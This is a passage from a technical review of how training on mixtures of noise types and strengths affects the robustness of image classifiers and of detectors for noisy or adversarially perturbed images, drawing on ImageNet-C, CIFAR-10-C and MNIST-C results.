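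The difficulty is that L is large. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, describe an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that assigned a probability of 99.9995% to the right answer on one clean image. They found an attacked version of the image, at a distance of only 0.12, for which it assigned 61.4% to a wrong answer. If the loss is one minus the probability of the right answer, it rose by at least 0.61, so L is at least 5.1. Multiplying this by 1.1 gives a bound above 5 for a loss that can't exceed 1.

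L describes the worst direction, and random noise almost never points that way. Ford and colleagues calculate that if a linear classifier gets 99% of noisy copies of an image right at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, 24 times as far. The neural networks they tested came close to this relationship between accuracy under noise and distance to the nearest error.

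A detector needs a larger L to catch weaker noise, and a larger L loosens the bound. FGSM noise at ε = 0.01 moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.55. To catch it, a detector must raise its output from near 0 to near 1 over that distance, so L must be at least about 1.8. The bound for a move of 1.1 is then about 2, which is again vacuous.

Training can reduce this sensitivity. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) adds a penalty on the loss gradient when training classifiers on altered images. The penalty made the predicted probabilities much better calibrated but left robustness to corruptions largely unchanged. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) guarantees performance on shifted test data, including corrupted data, if the shift stays within a set distance. To use this guarantee, the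 designer has to know in advance how far the test noise will be from the training data.

### Matching only the features that matter

Both distances count every difference between two noises, including those that have no effect on the model's output. Aaronson and colleagues prove a guarantee that ignores such differences. Suppose the right answer and the trained model's output each depend on only a few input features. With enough training data, a model that fits all its training examples will have low error on any test distribution in which those features are distributed as they were in training. The rest of the distribution can change so much that the total variation distance is 1.

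The training and test data have to match in the features the model uses as well as in the features that determine the right answer. In an example from the paper, the right answer is x₁, and a second feature x₂ is 0 throughout training. A model that outputs x₁ when x₂ = 0 and the opposite when x₂ = 1 fits the training data perfectly, but it gets every test example wrong if x₂ is always 1 in the test.

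Uniform and Gaussian noise with the same σ illustrate the theorem's idea. About 8% of Gaussian values fall outside the uniform noise's range, or around 256 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so the two noise distributions over whole images hardly overlap. But the one-feature detector uses only the average squared residual, whose expected value at σ = 1 is 2 for both. With 100 pixels, the detector trained on Gaussian noise misses about 0.9% of Gaussian images and 0.5% of uniform ones.

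Even this condition is stricter than necessary. At σ = 2 the feature's distribution no longer matches, so the theorem gives no guarantee. The detector still works because the scores have moved away from the threshold on the correct side.

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) bounds a classifier's error after training on altered images by the sum of the training error, a complexity term, and the total variation distance between the original data and the test data. Changing the training noise can reduce the first two terms but doesn't change the distance, which is often close to 1 for noisy images.

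Yoo and Yoon also argue that altered images close to the originals give the most robustness, but their results only partly support this. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, 10% of AugMix's altered images were within a distance of 0.5 of the original, compared with 0.1% of PixMix's. Yet PixMix reduced the error on corrupted images from 59% to 35%, while AugMix reduced it only to 43%.

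### Frequency

Most tests of similarity use ImageNet-C or its smaller counterpart, CIFAR-10-C. The 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Any image is a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves describe gradual changes across the picture, and high-frequency waves describe fine detail. Natural images consist mostly of low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise contains all frequencies equally. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposes that noise training makes a classifier rely less on fine detail and more on coarse structure. Noise training should therefore help against high-frequency corruptions and hurt against those that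 mainly affect low frequencies, such as fog and contrast changes.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of their CIFAR-10 classifiers, averaged over five severities. The Gaussian classifier was trained on noise with σ between 0 and 0.1. Adversarial training uses attack noise, recomputed against the classifier as it learns. The last classifier was trained without noise, but a filter removed fine detail from all its images.

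| Test images | Ordinary | Gaussian training | Adversarial training | Fine detail removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96 | 94 | 87 | 92 |
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 74 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 92 |
| Gaussian blur | 73 | 79 | 82 | 89 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 86 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 82 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 69 |

The last column is the best evidence for the frequency account, because removing fine detail alone produced the same trade-off. Yin and colleagues also added noise of a fixed size at selected frequencies. The ordinary classifier made fewer than half as many errors as the two trained on noise at the lowest frequencies, but did far worse at high frequencies.

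Training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption doesn't guarantee robustness to it. When Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on noise with the same frequencies as fog, its accuracy on the densest fog fell from 74% to 46%, although it became more robust to individual low-frequency waves. Their explanation is that a classifier can learn to ignore fine detail but can't easily do without coarse structure, since natural images consist mostly of it. Another possible reason is that the noise matches fog only in the strength of each wave. A picture's appearance also depends on how the waves line up, which random noise doesn't reproduce.

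The frequencies in attack noise vary with the classifier being attacked. Attacks on the ordinary classifier contained more high frequencies than natural images do, while those on the adversarially trained one shifted towards low frequencies. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. A detector that relies on high-frequency noise might therefore work with one classifier and fail with another.

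The frequency results for classifiers don't apply directly to detectors. Blur and Gaussian noise both change the high frequencies, so a classifier that ignores fine detail can cope with either. But noise adds high-frequency energy and blur removes it, so the one-feature detector labels blurred images as clean. Lower contrast also shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels, so the detector would probably miss low-contrast images too.

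### Distance in a network's features

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measure similarity using the last hidden layer of a classifier that had no noise training. They apply a distortion to a set of images and record the average change in that layer's values, which gives one vector f per distortion. They then compare the test corruption c with a large sample A of distortions from the training mixture and keep only the distance to the nearest:

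d = min over a in A of ‖ f(a) − average f(c) ‖.

They use the nearest sample because a small share of relevant training noise can be enough. In one experiment they trained classifiers on impulse noise and motion blur in varying proportions. As the share of impulse noise fell, the average of the training mixture moved steadily away from it, but the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share was almost zero. A varied mixture can be close to many test noises even if its average is far from all of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a bound with the same structure for teams of learning agents. The error on a new task is at most the training error plus 2L times the distance to the nearest training task.

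To test their measure, Mintun and colleagues took nine simple image transformations, such as rotation and colour changes, and trained classifiers on all 512 subsets. On 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Some of the similarities between transformations and corruptions are easy to see. Overlaid copies of a shifted image look like motion blur, and solarize, a colour transformation, creates bright pixels, as impulse noise does. The measure did poorly on brightness, perhaps because brightness varies so much between images.

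They then built a new benchmark from corruptions that were very different from those in ImageNet-C but about as hard for an ordinary classifier. Patch Gaussian, which adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, had reduced the error on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 49.3%. On the new benchmark, it reduced the error only from 57.7% to 56.6%. For AugMix, which combines many transformations, the improvement shrank from 8.9 points to 5.3. Both methods had therefore benefited from their similarity to ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian much more than AugMix.

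Calculating the distance requires examples of the test corruption, so it can't certify coverage of an unknown one. Another approach treats noise types as a random sample. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) proves a probabilistic guarantee for a new distribution drawn from the same population as the training distributions. Mintun and colleagues draw a similar analogy but point out that ImageNet-C has only 15 corruption types, a tiny sample by machine learning standards. The random-sample assumption also doesn't fit an attacker, who chooses the noise deliberately.

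For a detector, it would make more sense to measure distance in its own features, because a classifier's last layer names objects and may hardly change under noise that a detector should catch. The detector of generated images that Ojha and colleagues examined is an encouraging example, since the diffusion images it missed lay among the real photographs in its features.

### Adversarial training as a test case

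Adversarial training is a hard case for both accounts because its noise is specialised. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier with an adversarially trained one. On ImageNet-C, the ordinary classifier was 39.2% accurate and the adversarially trained one 29.1%. The adversarially trained classifier was also less accurate on clean images, at 60.5% compared with 75.2%, so the last two columns divide each accuracy by the same classifier's accuracy on clean images.

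| Corruption | Ordinary (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Ordinary, relative to clean | Adversarial training, relative to clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 39.2 | 29.1 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Fog | 45.8 | 5.8 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Contrast | 39.1 | 7.8 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Defocus blur | 38.7 | 21.4 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3 | 20.5 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Glass blur | 26.8 | 30.8 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
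| Pixelation | 44.8 | 53.4 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| JPEG compression | 53.4 | 56.3 | 0.71 | 0.93 |

Much of the ten-point drop thus comes from the classifier being less accurate overall. Relative to clean accuracy, the large losses are on fog and contrast and the large gains are on pixelation and JPEG compression, as the frequency account predicts. That account doesn't predict the losses on defocus blur and Gaussian noise. The loss on Gaussian noise may be peculiar to this model, since a larger network with a different form of adversarial training scored 35.2% on it, almost the same as the 35.7% of its ordinarily trained counterpart. On fog, the larger network scored 4.6%, compared with 49.1% for its counterpart.

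Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77% to 81%, but did badly on fog and contrast. Ford and colleagues measured accuracy drops at the highest severity from 77% to 44% on fog and from 86% to 55% on contrast. The harm to accuracy on these two corruptions is therefore much better established than any effect on the average.

File compression can hide such harm. The public ImageNet-C images were saved as JPEG files after being corrupted, and the compression changed them again. Ford and colleagues compared a classifier trained on Gaussian noise with an ordinary classifier on the densest fog. On uncompressed images, their accuracies were 39.6% and 51.0%. On the public files, the gap was smaller (40.3% and 42.9%), mainly because the ordinary classifier did worse. This may be why Rusak and colleagues, who used the public files, found that Gaussian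 training reduced accuracy on fog by only about two points.

On the handwritten digits of MNIST, by contrast, Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained classifier was less accurate than an ordinary one on three of four kinds of random distortion. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 27.5% on pepper noise, from 96.9% to 78.2% on Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, and from 63.3% to 47.1% on noise confined to the main directions in which digits vary. It rose from 89.5% to 93.2% on randomly warped digits.

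Ford and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. Almost every pixel in MNIST is close to black or white, so a network can remove small changes by rounding each pixel to whichever is nearer. Rounding fails when the changes are larger. For example, with a cut-off at mid-grey, Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 causes about 5% of black pixels to be rounded to white.

Frequency doesn't explain the MNIST results well. Rusak and colleagues tested an adversarially trained classifier from the same developers on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted digits. Brightness changes and fog are both low-frequency corruptions, but the classifier was less accurate than an ordinary one on brightness changes (27% versus 88%) and more accurate on fog (63% versus 50%).

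## Mixing noise strengths

The simplest training mixture uses one noise type at several strengths. For each image, the training program draws a new σ or ε from a list or an interval and adds noise of that strength. Rusak and colleagues trained classifiers with σ drawn from the list 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38, where each value is about one and a half times the last, and left half of every batch clean. Ford and colleagues also trained classifiers, but drew σ uniformly between 0 and an upper limit and added noise to every image. Metzen and colleagues used a similar scheme to train a detector against their attack, which targets the classifier and detector together. They altered each image with probability 0.5 and drew a new λ, which sets the balance between the two targets, from the range 0 to 1.

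A detector needs the clean share because clean images are its only examples with the label 0. A classifier can be trained without it, though including it helps preserve accuracy on clean images. The lower end of the interval also matters more for a detector. When σ is close to 0, a detector is trained to label nearly clean images "noisy", whereas the noise doesn't change a classifier's labels.

### The price of weak noise

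The one-feature detector, which scores an image by the average squared residual of 100 pixels, shows how a mixture changes the threshold. The table assumes that half the training images are clean and that the detector flags an image when p exceeds 0.5. Training on σ = 1 alone then gives the threshold of 1.39 mentioned earlier, slightly above the threshold that balances the errors.

| Training noise | Threshold | Clean images flagged | σ = 0.3 caught | σ = 0.5 caught | σ = 1 caught |
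|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1 | 1.39 | 0.3% | 3% | 22% | 98.5% |
| σ = 1 and σ = 2, equally often | 1.41 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 98.1% |
| σ = 0.3 and σ = 1, equally often | 1.21 | 7% | 22% | 59% | 99.7% |
| σ uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.17 | 12% | 31% | 68% | 99.8% |

Adding strong noise to the training mixture doesn't help here. Images with σ = 2 have an average score of 5, so the detector already caught nearly all of them. They also replace half the σ = 1 images, which raises the threshold slightly and makes weaker noise harder to catch. Adding weak noise extends the detector's range. Images with weak noise score between clean images and those with strong noise, so a threshold low enough to catch them also catches images with stronger noise.

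Even with σ = 0.3 in the mixture, the detector catches only 22% of those images. Catching half of them requires lowering the threshold to 1.09, their average score. That threshold is only 0.64 standard deviations above the clean average, so the detector then wrongly flags about 26% of clean images.

The same calculation works for any strength. Catching half the images with noise σ requires a threshold of 1 + σ². With n residuals, clean scores have a standard deviation of √(2/n), so

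false positive rate = 1 − Φ( σ²·√(n/2) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a false positive rate of 2%, the weakest noise that the detector can catch half the time has σ = 0.54 with 100 residuals and σ = 0.23 with the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Halving this limit takes 16 times as many pixels.

On a CIFAR-10 image, σ = 0.3 is above the limit, so mixing does little harm. Training on equal amounts of σ = 0.3 and σ = 1 puts the threshold just under 1.05, where the detector catches 93% of the weak noise and flags 2.7% of clean images. Training on σ = 1 alone would miss almost all of the weak noise. Mixing soon stops working as the noise gets weaker, since catching half the images with σ = 0.1 would mean flagging 35% of clean ones. No choice of strengths helps with blur, because additive noise raises the score at every strength and blur lowers it.

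### What detector experiments add

In the example, mixing only has the effect of lowering the threshold, since the score S stays the same. Mixing may help a neural network more, because it can also change the network's features. Weak examples in the training data increase the loss when the network misses faint noise. Weak training noise can also extend detection to similar attacks. Sterneck and colleagues trained a detector on their weakest PGD attack, and it also caught FGSM at every strength they tried, with 99.8% accuracy.

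It may also help to keep some strong noise, because a detector trained only on very faint noise may learn nothing, as Metzen and colleagues found with their weakest ℓ2 attack. In a mixture, the detector might first learn from the strong examples, and the weak ones might then teach it to detect fainter noise. This is a conjecture, since Metzen and colleagues did not train a detector on both strengths together.

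Two works from 2025 varied the strength of the test attack. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) tested an existing detector, EPS-AD, on unseen attacks. EPS-AD's average AUROC was 0.94 at ε = 8/255 and 16/255 but notably lower at 4/255, so the weaker attacks were harder to tell from clean images, as expected from the example.

In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), the effect of noise strength depended on the detection score. The paper's detector looks for inconsistencies between a classifier's layers and combines two scores, RT and LT. On CIFAR-10, with ε between 0.01 and 0.1, RT's AUROC generally rose with ε, but LT's often fell. The combined score varied more smoothly than either. For a feature like LT, strong noise can be the difficult case, and a mixture containing only weak noise might not cover it. Neither work compares a detector trained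 on mixed strengths with one trained on the best single strength, and the closest evidence comes from classifiers.

### One strength or five

Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 classifier already trained on clean ImageNet images. In one version they used a single σ throughout, and in another they drew σ from a list. The table compares the best single value, σ = 0.5, with the list of five values given above. The entries are percentage accuracies averaged over the five severities of ImageNet-C.

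| Test images | No noise training | Five strengths, 0.08 to 0.38 | Single σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.1 | 76.1 | 75.9 |
| All 15 corruptions | 39.2 | 49.2 | 49.4 |
| The 12 that are not noise | 42.3 | 45.2 | 47.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 67 | 58 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 64 | 57 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 43 | 47 |
| Glass blur | 27 | 33 | 38 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 50 | 55 |
| Fog | 46 | 45 | 44 |

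The two classifiers nearly tied over all 15 corruptions, but the five-strength classifier did much better on noise and the single-strength one did better on most of the rest. Part of the five-strength classifier's advantage on noise comes from training on exactly the five strengths that ImageNet-C uses for Gaussian noise. On that corruption it is close to being a specialist, while the single-strength classifier has a generalisation gap of about nine points.

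Rusak and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen single σ is enough and that sampling from a set of σ values harms robustness to corruptions other than noise. The table doesn't establish the second point, because the two classifiers were trained on noise that differed in strength as well as variety. The strongest noise in the mixture was σ = 0.38 and the average was about 0.2. The mixture may have done worse on blur only because it lacked σ = 0.5. A fairer test would add 0.5 to the mixture or compare the mixture with a single σ near 0.2.

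A designer who doesn't know the test corruption also has to find the best σ. Rusak and colleagues identified 0.5 as the best value using results on ImageNet-C itself. The value seems to work in some other cases too. On the corrupted digits of MNIST-C, σ of about 0.5 was again best and raised accuracy from 86.9% to 92.4%. With a different ImageNet network, Inception v3, σ = 0.4 and σ = 0.5 gave similar results, 49.5% and 50.2%.

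These results also suggest that classifiers need strong training noise, while detectors need weak noise. The best single σ for the classifier was stronger than any Gaussian noise in the test. A classifier that can identify objects through heavy noise has usually learned to handle lighter noise too, but a detector that recognises heavy noise may miss anything fainter. Training a detector with a classifier's noise settings could therefore leave out the weak noise it most needs.

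### Weaker gains from a uniform range

Ford and colleagues gained much less accuracy from noise training. They trained Inception v3 from scratch with σ uniform between 0 and 0.4, and its accuracy on the public ImageNet-C files rose from 38.8% to 42.7%. When Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned the same kind of network at a single σ = 0.4, with half of each batch clean, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 49.5%.

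The two procedures also differed in their share of clean images and their starting point, so the mixed strengths may not explain all of the difference in results. The starting point probably accounts for some of it, since Rusak and colleagues got worse results when they trained ResNet-50 from scratch with noise. The effect of leaving out clean images is harder to judge, because a quarter of the images in Ford and colleagues' mixture had σ below 0.1 and were nearly clean.

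JPEG compression of the test images can also reduce the benefit of training on a range of noise strengths. Ford and colleagues' training with Gaussian noise raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on freshly generated Gaussian noise, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the public files, which were compressed after the noise was added. Rusak and colleagues' version reached 60.8% on the compressed files, though it is unclear which part of their procedure made the difference.

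Ford and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show that a wide range can do harm. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for two upper limits.

| Test images | No noise training | σ from 0 to 0.1 | σ from 0 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions | 76.3 | 81.2 | 74.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 91.1 | 84.6 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 58.9 | 41.5 |

The classifier trained on the wider range did worse even on speckle noise, although that range includes every strength in the narrower one. Only a quarter of its training images had σ below 0.1, and the rest were harder to classify. The best σ was much higher on ImageNet, probably because its images are larger. They have about 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, and shapes in them remain visible under noise that would obscure a CIFAR-10 image. Even on ImageNet, raising the upper limit on σ from 0.1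 to 0.8 lowered Ford and colleagues' accuracy on clean images from 75.5% to 72.4%.

### Consistency across strengths

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, use mixed strengths in a different way. Their method, DiGN, trains the classifier to name objects in clean images only. A second term in the loss then asks it to give the same class probabilities when noise is added:

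loss = cross-entropy on x + w · average of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + σz) ).

Here p(x) is the classifier's set of class probabilities, w is a weight, and σ is drawn uniformly between 0 and σ_max. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. On CIFAR-10 the researchers used σ_max = 0.2 and three noisy copies of each image.

For very weak noise, the KL term at a fixed σ is about (σ²/2)·T, where T measures how sensitive the probabilities are to the pixels. Averaging over the range of σ up to σ_max gives (σ_max²/6)·T. A single σ of σ_max/√3, or 0.115 in this case, gives exactly the same penalty, so in this approximation training with many strengths has no advantage over training with one suitable strength. Any benefit from varying the strength must come from noise too strong for the approximation to hold.

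The experiments show a benefit, although the comparison is uneven. The "noise" columns below give the mean over impulse, shot and speckle noise. They exclude Gaussian noise because the classifiers were trained on it.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 noise | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 94.3 | 60.3 | 75.8 | 30.6 |
| Single σ = 0.1 | 90.4 | 85.2 | 66.7 | 57.9 |
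| σ from 0 to 0.2, no KL term | 91.6 | 89.9 | 67.8 | 65.5 |
| DiGN | 93.6 | 90.9 | 72.8 | 68.4 |

Most of the improvement on noise came with the change from one strength to a range. The KL term improved accuracy on noise by less but recovered much of the accuracy lost on clean images. But the range also contained stronger noise than the single σ = 0.1. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 was on impulse noise, from 80.2% to 89.1%. Impulse noise changes individual pixels a great deal, so the stronger training noise may explain this gain. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also chose the single σ for its accuracy on all corruptions but tuned DiGN for accuracy on noise. As in Rusak and colleagues' comparison, variety and strength changed together, this time in favour of the mixture.

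DiGN mostly covers noise. Across all CIFAR-10-C corruptions except Gaussian noise, it scored 86.3%, compared with 89.3% for training with AugMix. Using both together gave 90.7%.

A detector can't use the KL term in this form, because it must give different outputs for x and x + σz. A designer could instead train the detector to give the same output for two noisy copies of x with different noise strengths, both of which have the label 1.

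### How often to use each strength

Drawing σ uniformly is a convention. Gnansambandam and Chan (2020) question it in *One Size Fits All* for denoisers, networks that remove noise from images. They derive an algorithm that finds the best sampling distribution for the worst case, and prove that it converges when the set of possible estimators is closed and convex. Neural networks don't satisfy this condition, so for them the algorithm solves a relaxed version of the problem.

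For the one-feature detector, the share of each noise strength in the training data matters most when the noise is near the limit of detection. When σ = 0.3 makes up a tenth of the noisy training images and σ = 1 the rest, it still catches the weak noise 84% of the time on CIFAR-10 images, with 0.8% false positives. With 100 residuals, it catches the weak noise only 3% of the time, about as often as if that noise were absent.

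Giving more weight to whichever strength has the highest error would be a mistake, because the noise may be too weak for any detector. *A Scalable Training Strategy for Blind Multi-Distribution Noise Removal* (2023), also about denoisers, avoids this by comparing the model f with a specialist at each noise setting θ. It looks for the f that minimises

the largest value, over all θ, of L_f(θ) − L_ideal(θ),

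where L_f is the model's loss and L_ideal the specialist's. Applied to a detector, this would give more training to strengths that a specialist catches and the shared model misses. With 100 residuals, σ = 0.3 would get less weight than its miss rate suggests, since even a specialist does badly on it.

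## Mixing noise types

A training mixture can vary the type of noise as well as its strength. For each image, the training program picks a type i with probability wᵢ, picks a strength for that type, and generates the noise. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, by Geirhos, Temme and colleagues, gives every type the same probability and draws strengths evenly from the levels in the test. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, by Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), draws one type and strength for every eight images to save computing time.

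Training on a mixture of noise types usually gives good results on every type in the mixture. For types outside it, the benefit ranges from almost none to substantial, and nearly all of these results come from classifiers.

### Several noises in one image

Both of these schemes apply only one type of noise to each image, but a photograph can be both blurred and grainy, and no mixture of single-noise images covers that case.

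Mixing noise types can cause problems for the one-feature detector, which scores an image by its average squared residual S over 100 pixels. If each noisy training image has either noise with σ = 1 or the blur that halves the residual variance, the detector needs two thresholds and flags scores above 1.33 or below 0.67. The table assumes that blurring a noisy image also halves the variance of the noise.

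| Test images | Mean of S | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1.8% |
| Noise only | 2 | 99.1% |
| Blur only | 0.5 | 99.1% |
| Blur, then noise | 1.5 | 78% |
| Noise, then blur | 1 | 1.8% |

When the blur comes second, the two changes cancel and the image gets a score like a clean one's. Adding such images to the training mixture wouldn't help this detector, because the damage doesn't show in S. A neural network could learn another feature, but only if the mixture included examples that required it. The number of combinations also grows quickly, since 15 noise types give 210 ordered pairs before any choice of strengths.

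### Good results on every listed type

In the earlier example with 100 pixels, the suitable rule was a threshold on S for dense noise and a limit on the largest residual for isolated spikes. A detector that flags an image when either rule does will catch at least as many images with each type of noise as the separate detector for that type. Its false positive rate is at most the sum of the two separate rates, which is 1.5%.

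The detector that Gong and colleagues trained on both FGSM and JSMA exceeded 99% accuracy on each. This result covers only the two attacks in the mixture, so it doesn't show whether training on both helps with a third. The results for NeuroTrace's multi-attack detector have the same limitation.

Covering more noise types can make a detector less sensitive to each. Suppose every noise needs its own feature and the designer allows 2% false positives in total. With one feature, the threshold is 2.05 standard deviations above the clean average. With ten features that share the false positives equally, each threshold must rise to about 2.88. A noise that raises its feature by three standard deviations is then caught 55% of the time instead of 83%. The loss is negligible for stronger noises, which may be why Gong and colleagues' detector did so well on both attacks.

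### Leaving one type out

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether training on a varied mixture prepares a classifier for a noise type missing from that mixture. They grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday classes, such as dog, car and chair, so random guessing is right 6.25% of the time. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers from scratch on ordinary colour images and on eight distortions: greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps only fine detail), phase noise (which shifts the waves that make up an image), rotation, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise.

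Each of the first networks trained on one kind of image for 100 passes through the data. They outperformed human observers on the distortion they had trained on, but on other distortions the training improved performance slightly in a few cases and reduced it in others. On uniform and salt-and-pepper noise, networks stayed close to chance unless they had trained on that exact noise.

The next networks trained for 200 passes on images, half with uniform noise and half with another distortion. They did better than the first group on their training distortions and on a few others. But a network trained for 200 passes on uniform noise alone also improved, so most of the gain may come from the longer training.

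Of the last two networks, one trained on everything except uniform noise and the other on everything except salt-and-pepper noise. Each reached high accuracy on all eight kinds of image in its mixture but only 11% to 14% on the noise left out, even though the mixture included the other pixel noise, which looks much the same to humans. A specialist scored above 70% on the omitted noise, so the generalisation gap was at least 56 points.

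A similar test on handwritten digits gave a milder result. In *MNIST-C*, Mu and Gilmer (2019) fine-tuned a small classifier, already trained on clean digits, on 30 of 31 corruptions, leaving out a different one each time. Average accuracy on the held-out corruption rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%, whereas training on all 31 gave 98.0%. The table shows some individual results, in percent.

| Test corruption | No corruption training | Trained on the other 30 | Trained on all 31 | Specialist |
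|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 56.3 | 87.4 | 96.9 | 99.1 |
| Fog | 91.7 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 99.3 |
| Zigzag lines | 91.8 | 96.1 | 97.9 | 99.1 |
| Impulse noise | 95.2 | 95.8 | 97.6 | 98.7 |
| Shot noise | 98.3 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 99.1 |
| Scaling | 96.0 | 85.4 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5 | 75.4 | 98.2 | 99.3 |

Accuracy rose on nine of the 15 corruptions in the final benchmark and fell on six. It rose by 31 points on translation, which shifts the digit, probably because the mixture contained rotation, shearing and scaling. Average accuracy on the other 14 fell by 0.6 points. The straight and dotted lines in the mixture may also have helped with zigzag lines. Training on a related type of noise doesn't always help, though. The classifier got much worse at digits with an inverted vertical stripe, even though the mixture contained fully inverted digits.

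The problem persists in newer work. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) trained three systems on inputs with missing parts and tested them on Gaussian noise. All three got worse, by different amounts.

### Why Gaussian training carried over

Rusak and colleagues got much better transfer from a single noise type. Training on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 more than doubled accuracy on impulse noise, which is similar to salt-and-pepper noise, and also helped with blur. Training on speckle noise alone raised impulse-noise accuracy from 24% to 49%.

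They also measured how much noise makes a classifier misread a typical image. Gaussian training raised the median size of that noise from 39.0 to 74.8 for Gaussian noise and from 39.1 to 74.9 for uniform noise. On a standard 224 × 224 colour image, these sizes correspond to σ of about 0.10 and 0.19. The ordinary classifier already tolerated both noises equally well, presumably because it combines so many pixels that only σ matters. If so, uniform noise was hardly a new type, and the result for impulse noise is better evidence of transfer.

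Rusak and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment used far stronger noise, and the noise settings confirm this. Geirhos and colleagues reduced the contrast to 30% and then added uniform noise of up to ±0.9. Relative to the remaining contrast, the strongest level is equivalent to σ = 1.7 on a full-contrast image, ignoring clipping. Three of their eight levels exceed σ = 0.5 on this scale. Their salt-and-pepper noise replaced up to 95% of the pixels.

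*Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs* (2026) found that classifiers did best when the training corruption was about as heavy as the test corruption. That result concerns changes in the strength of the corruption, whereas Geirhos and colleagues' classifiers failed when its type changed.

Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise also damage an image in different ways. Reducing the contrast to 30% leaves every clean pixel between 0.35 and 0.65. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white and leaves the rest intact, so a network can learn to ignore pixels outside that range and rely on those inside it. This rule fails on strong uniform noise. Once the noise reaches ±0.3, a pixel that ends up inside the range is equally likely to have any value there, whatever its original value, so the pixels the network relies on contain no information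 about the image.

This rule is only a guess about what the networks learned, and it would explain the failure in only one direction. A network trained on uniform noise should learn to average neighbouring pixels, which ought to help with moderate salt-and-pepper noise too. Its training images also contained many black and white pixels, because clipping affected 17% of pixels at ±0.6 and 44% at ±0.9.

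Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) provide the most useful comparison in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*. They took a VGG-19 classifier trained on clean images and continued its training on a mixture of clean images and images with heavy Gaussian noise, in which the signal made up only 0.2 of signal plus noise. They then tested it on salt-and-pepper noise made by Geirhos and colleagues' method. It did much better than the ordinary classifier, so strong training noise can't fully explain the earlier failure.

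Training from scratch isn't enough to explain it either. In the comparison that Rusak and colleagues published, the classifier that Ford and colleagues trained from scratch with Gaussian noise gained 3.7 points on that noise and 3.0 points on impulse noise. Both gains were small, but most of the benefit carried over. The four experiments together suggest an interaction:

| Starting point | Moderate training noise | Very strong training noise |
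|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Ford and colleagues: small gain, mostly carried over | Geirhos and colleagues: close to chance on the other noise |
| Already trained on clean images | Rusak and colleagues: large gain on impulse noise | Jang and colleagues: good transfer to salt-and-pepper noise |

Transfer failed only when networks were trained from scratch on very strong noise. A network that already recognises objects may adapt its existing features to the noise, while one that starts with heavily damaged images may learn a solution that works only for that damage. This explanation is also conjecture, because the experiments used different networks, shares of clean images and tests. None of these studies repeated Geirhos and colleagues' training with a network already trained on clean images, which would isolate the effect of the starting point.

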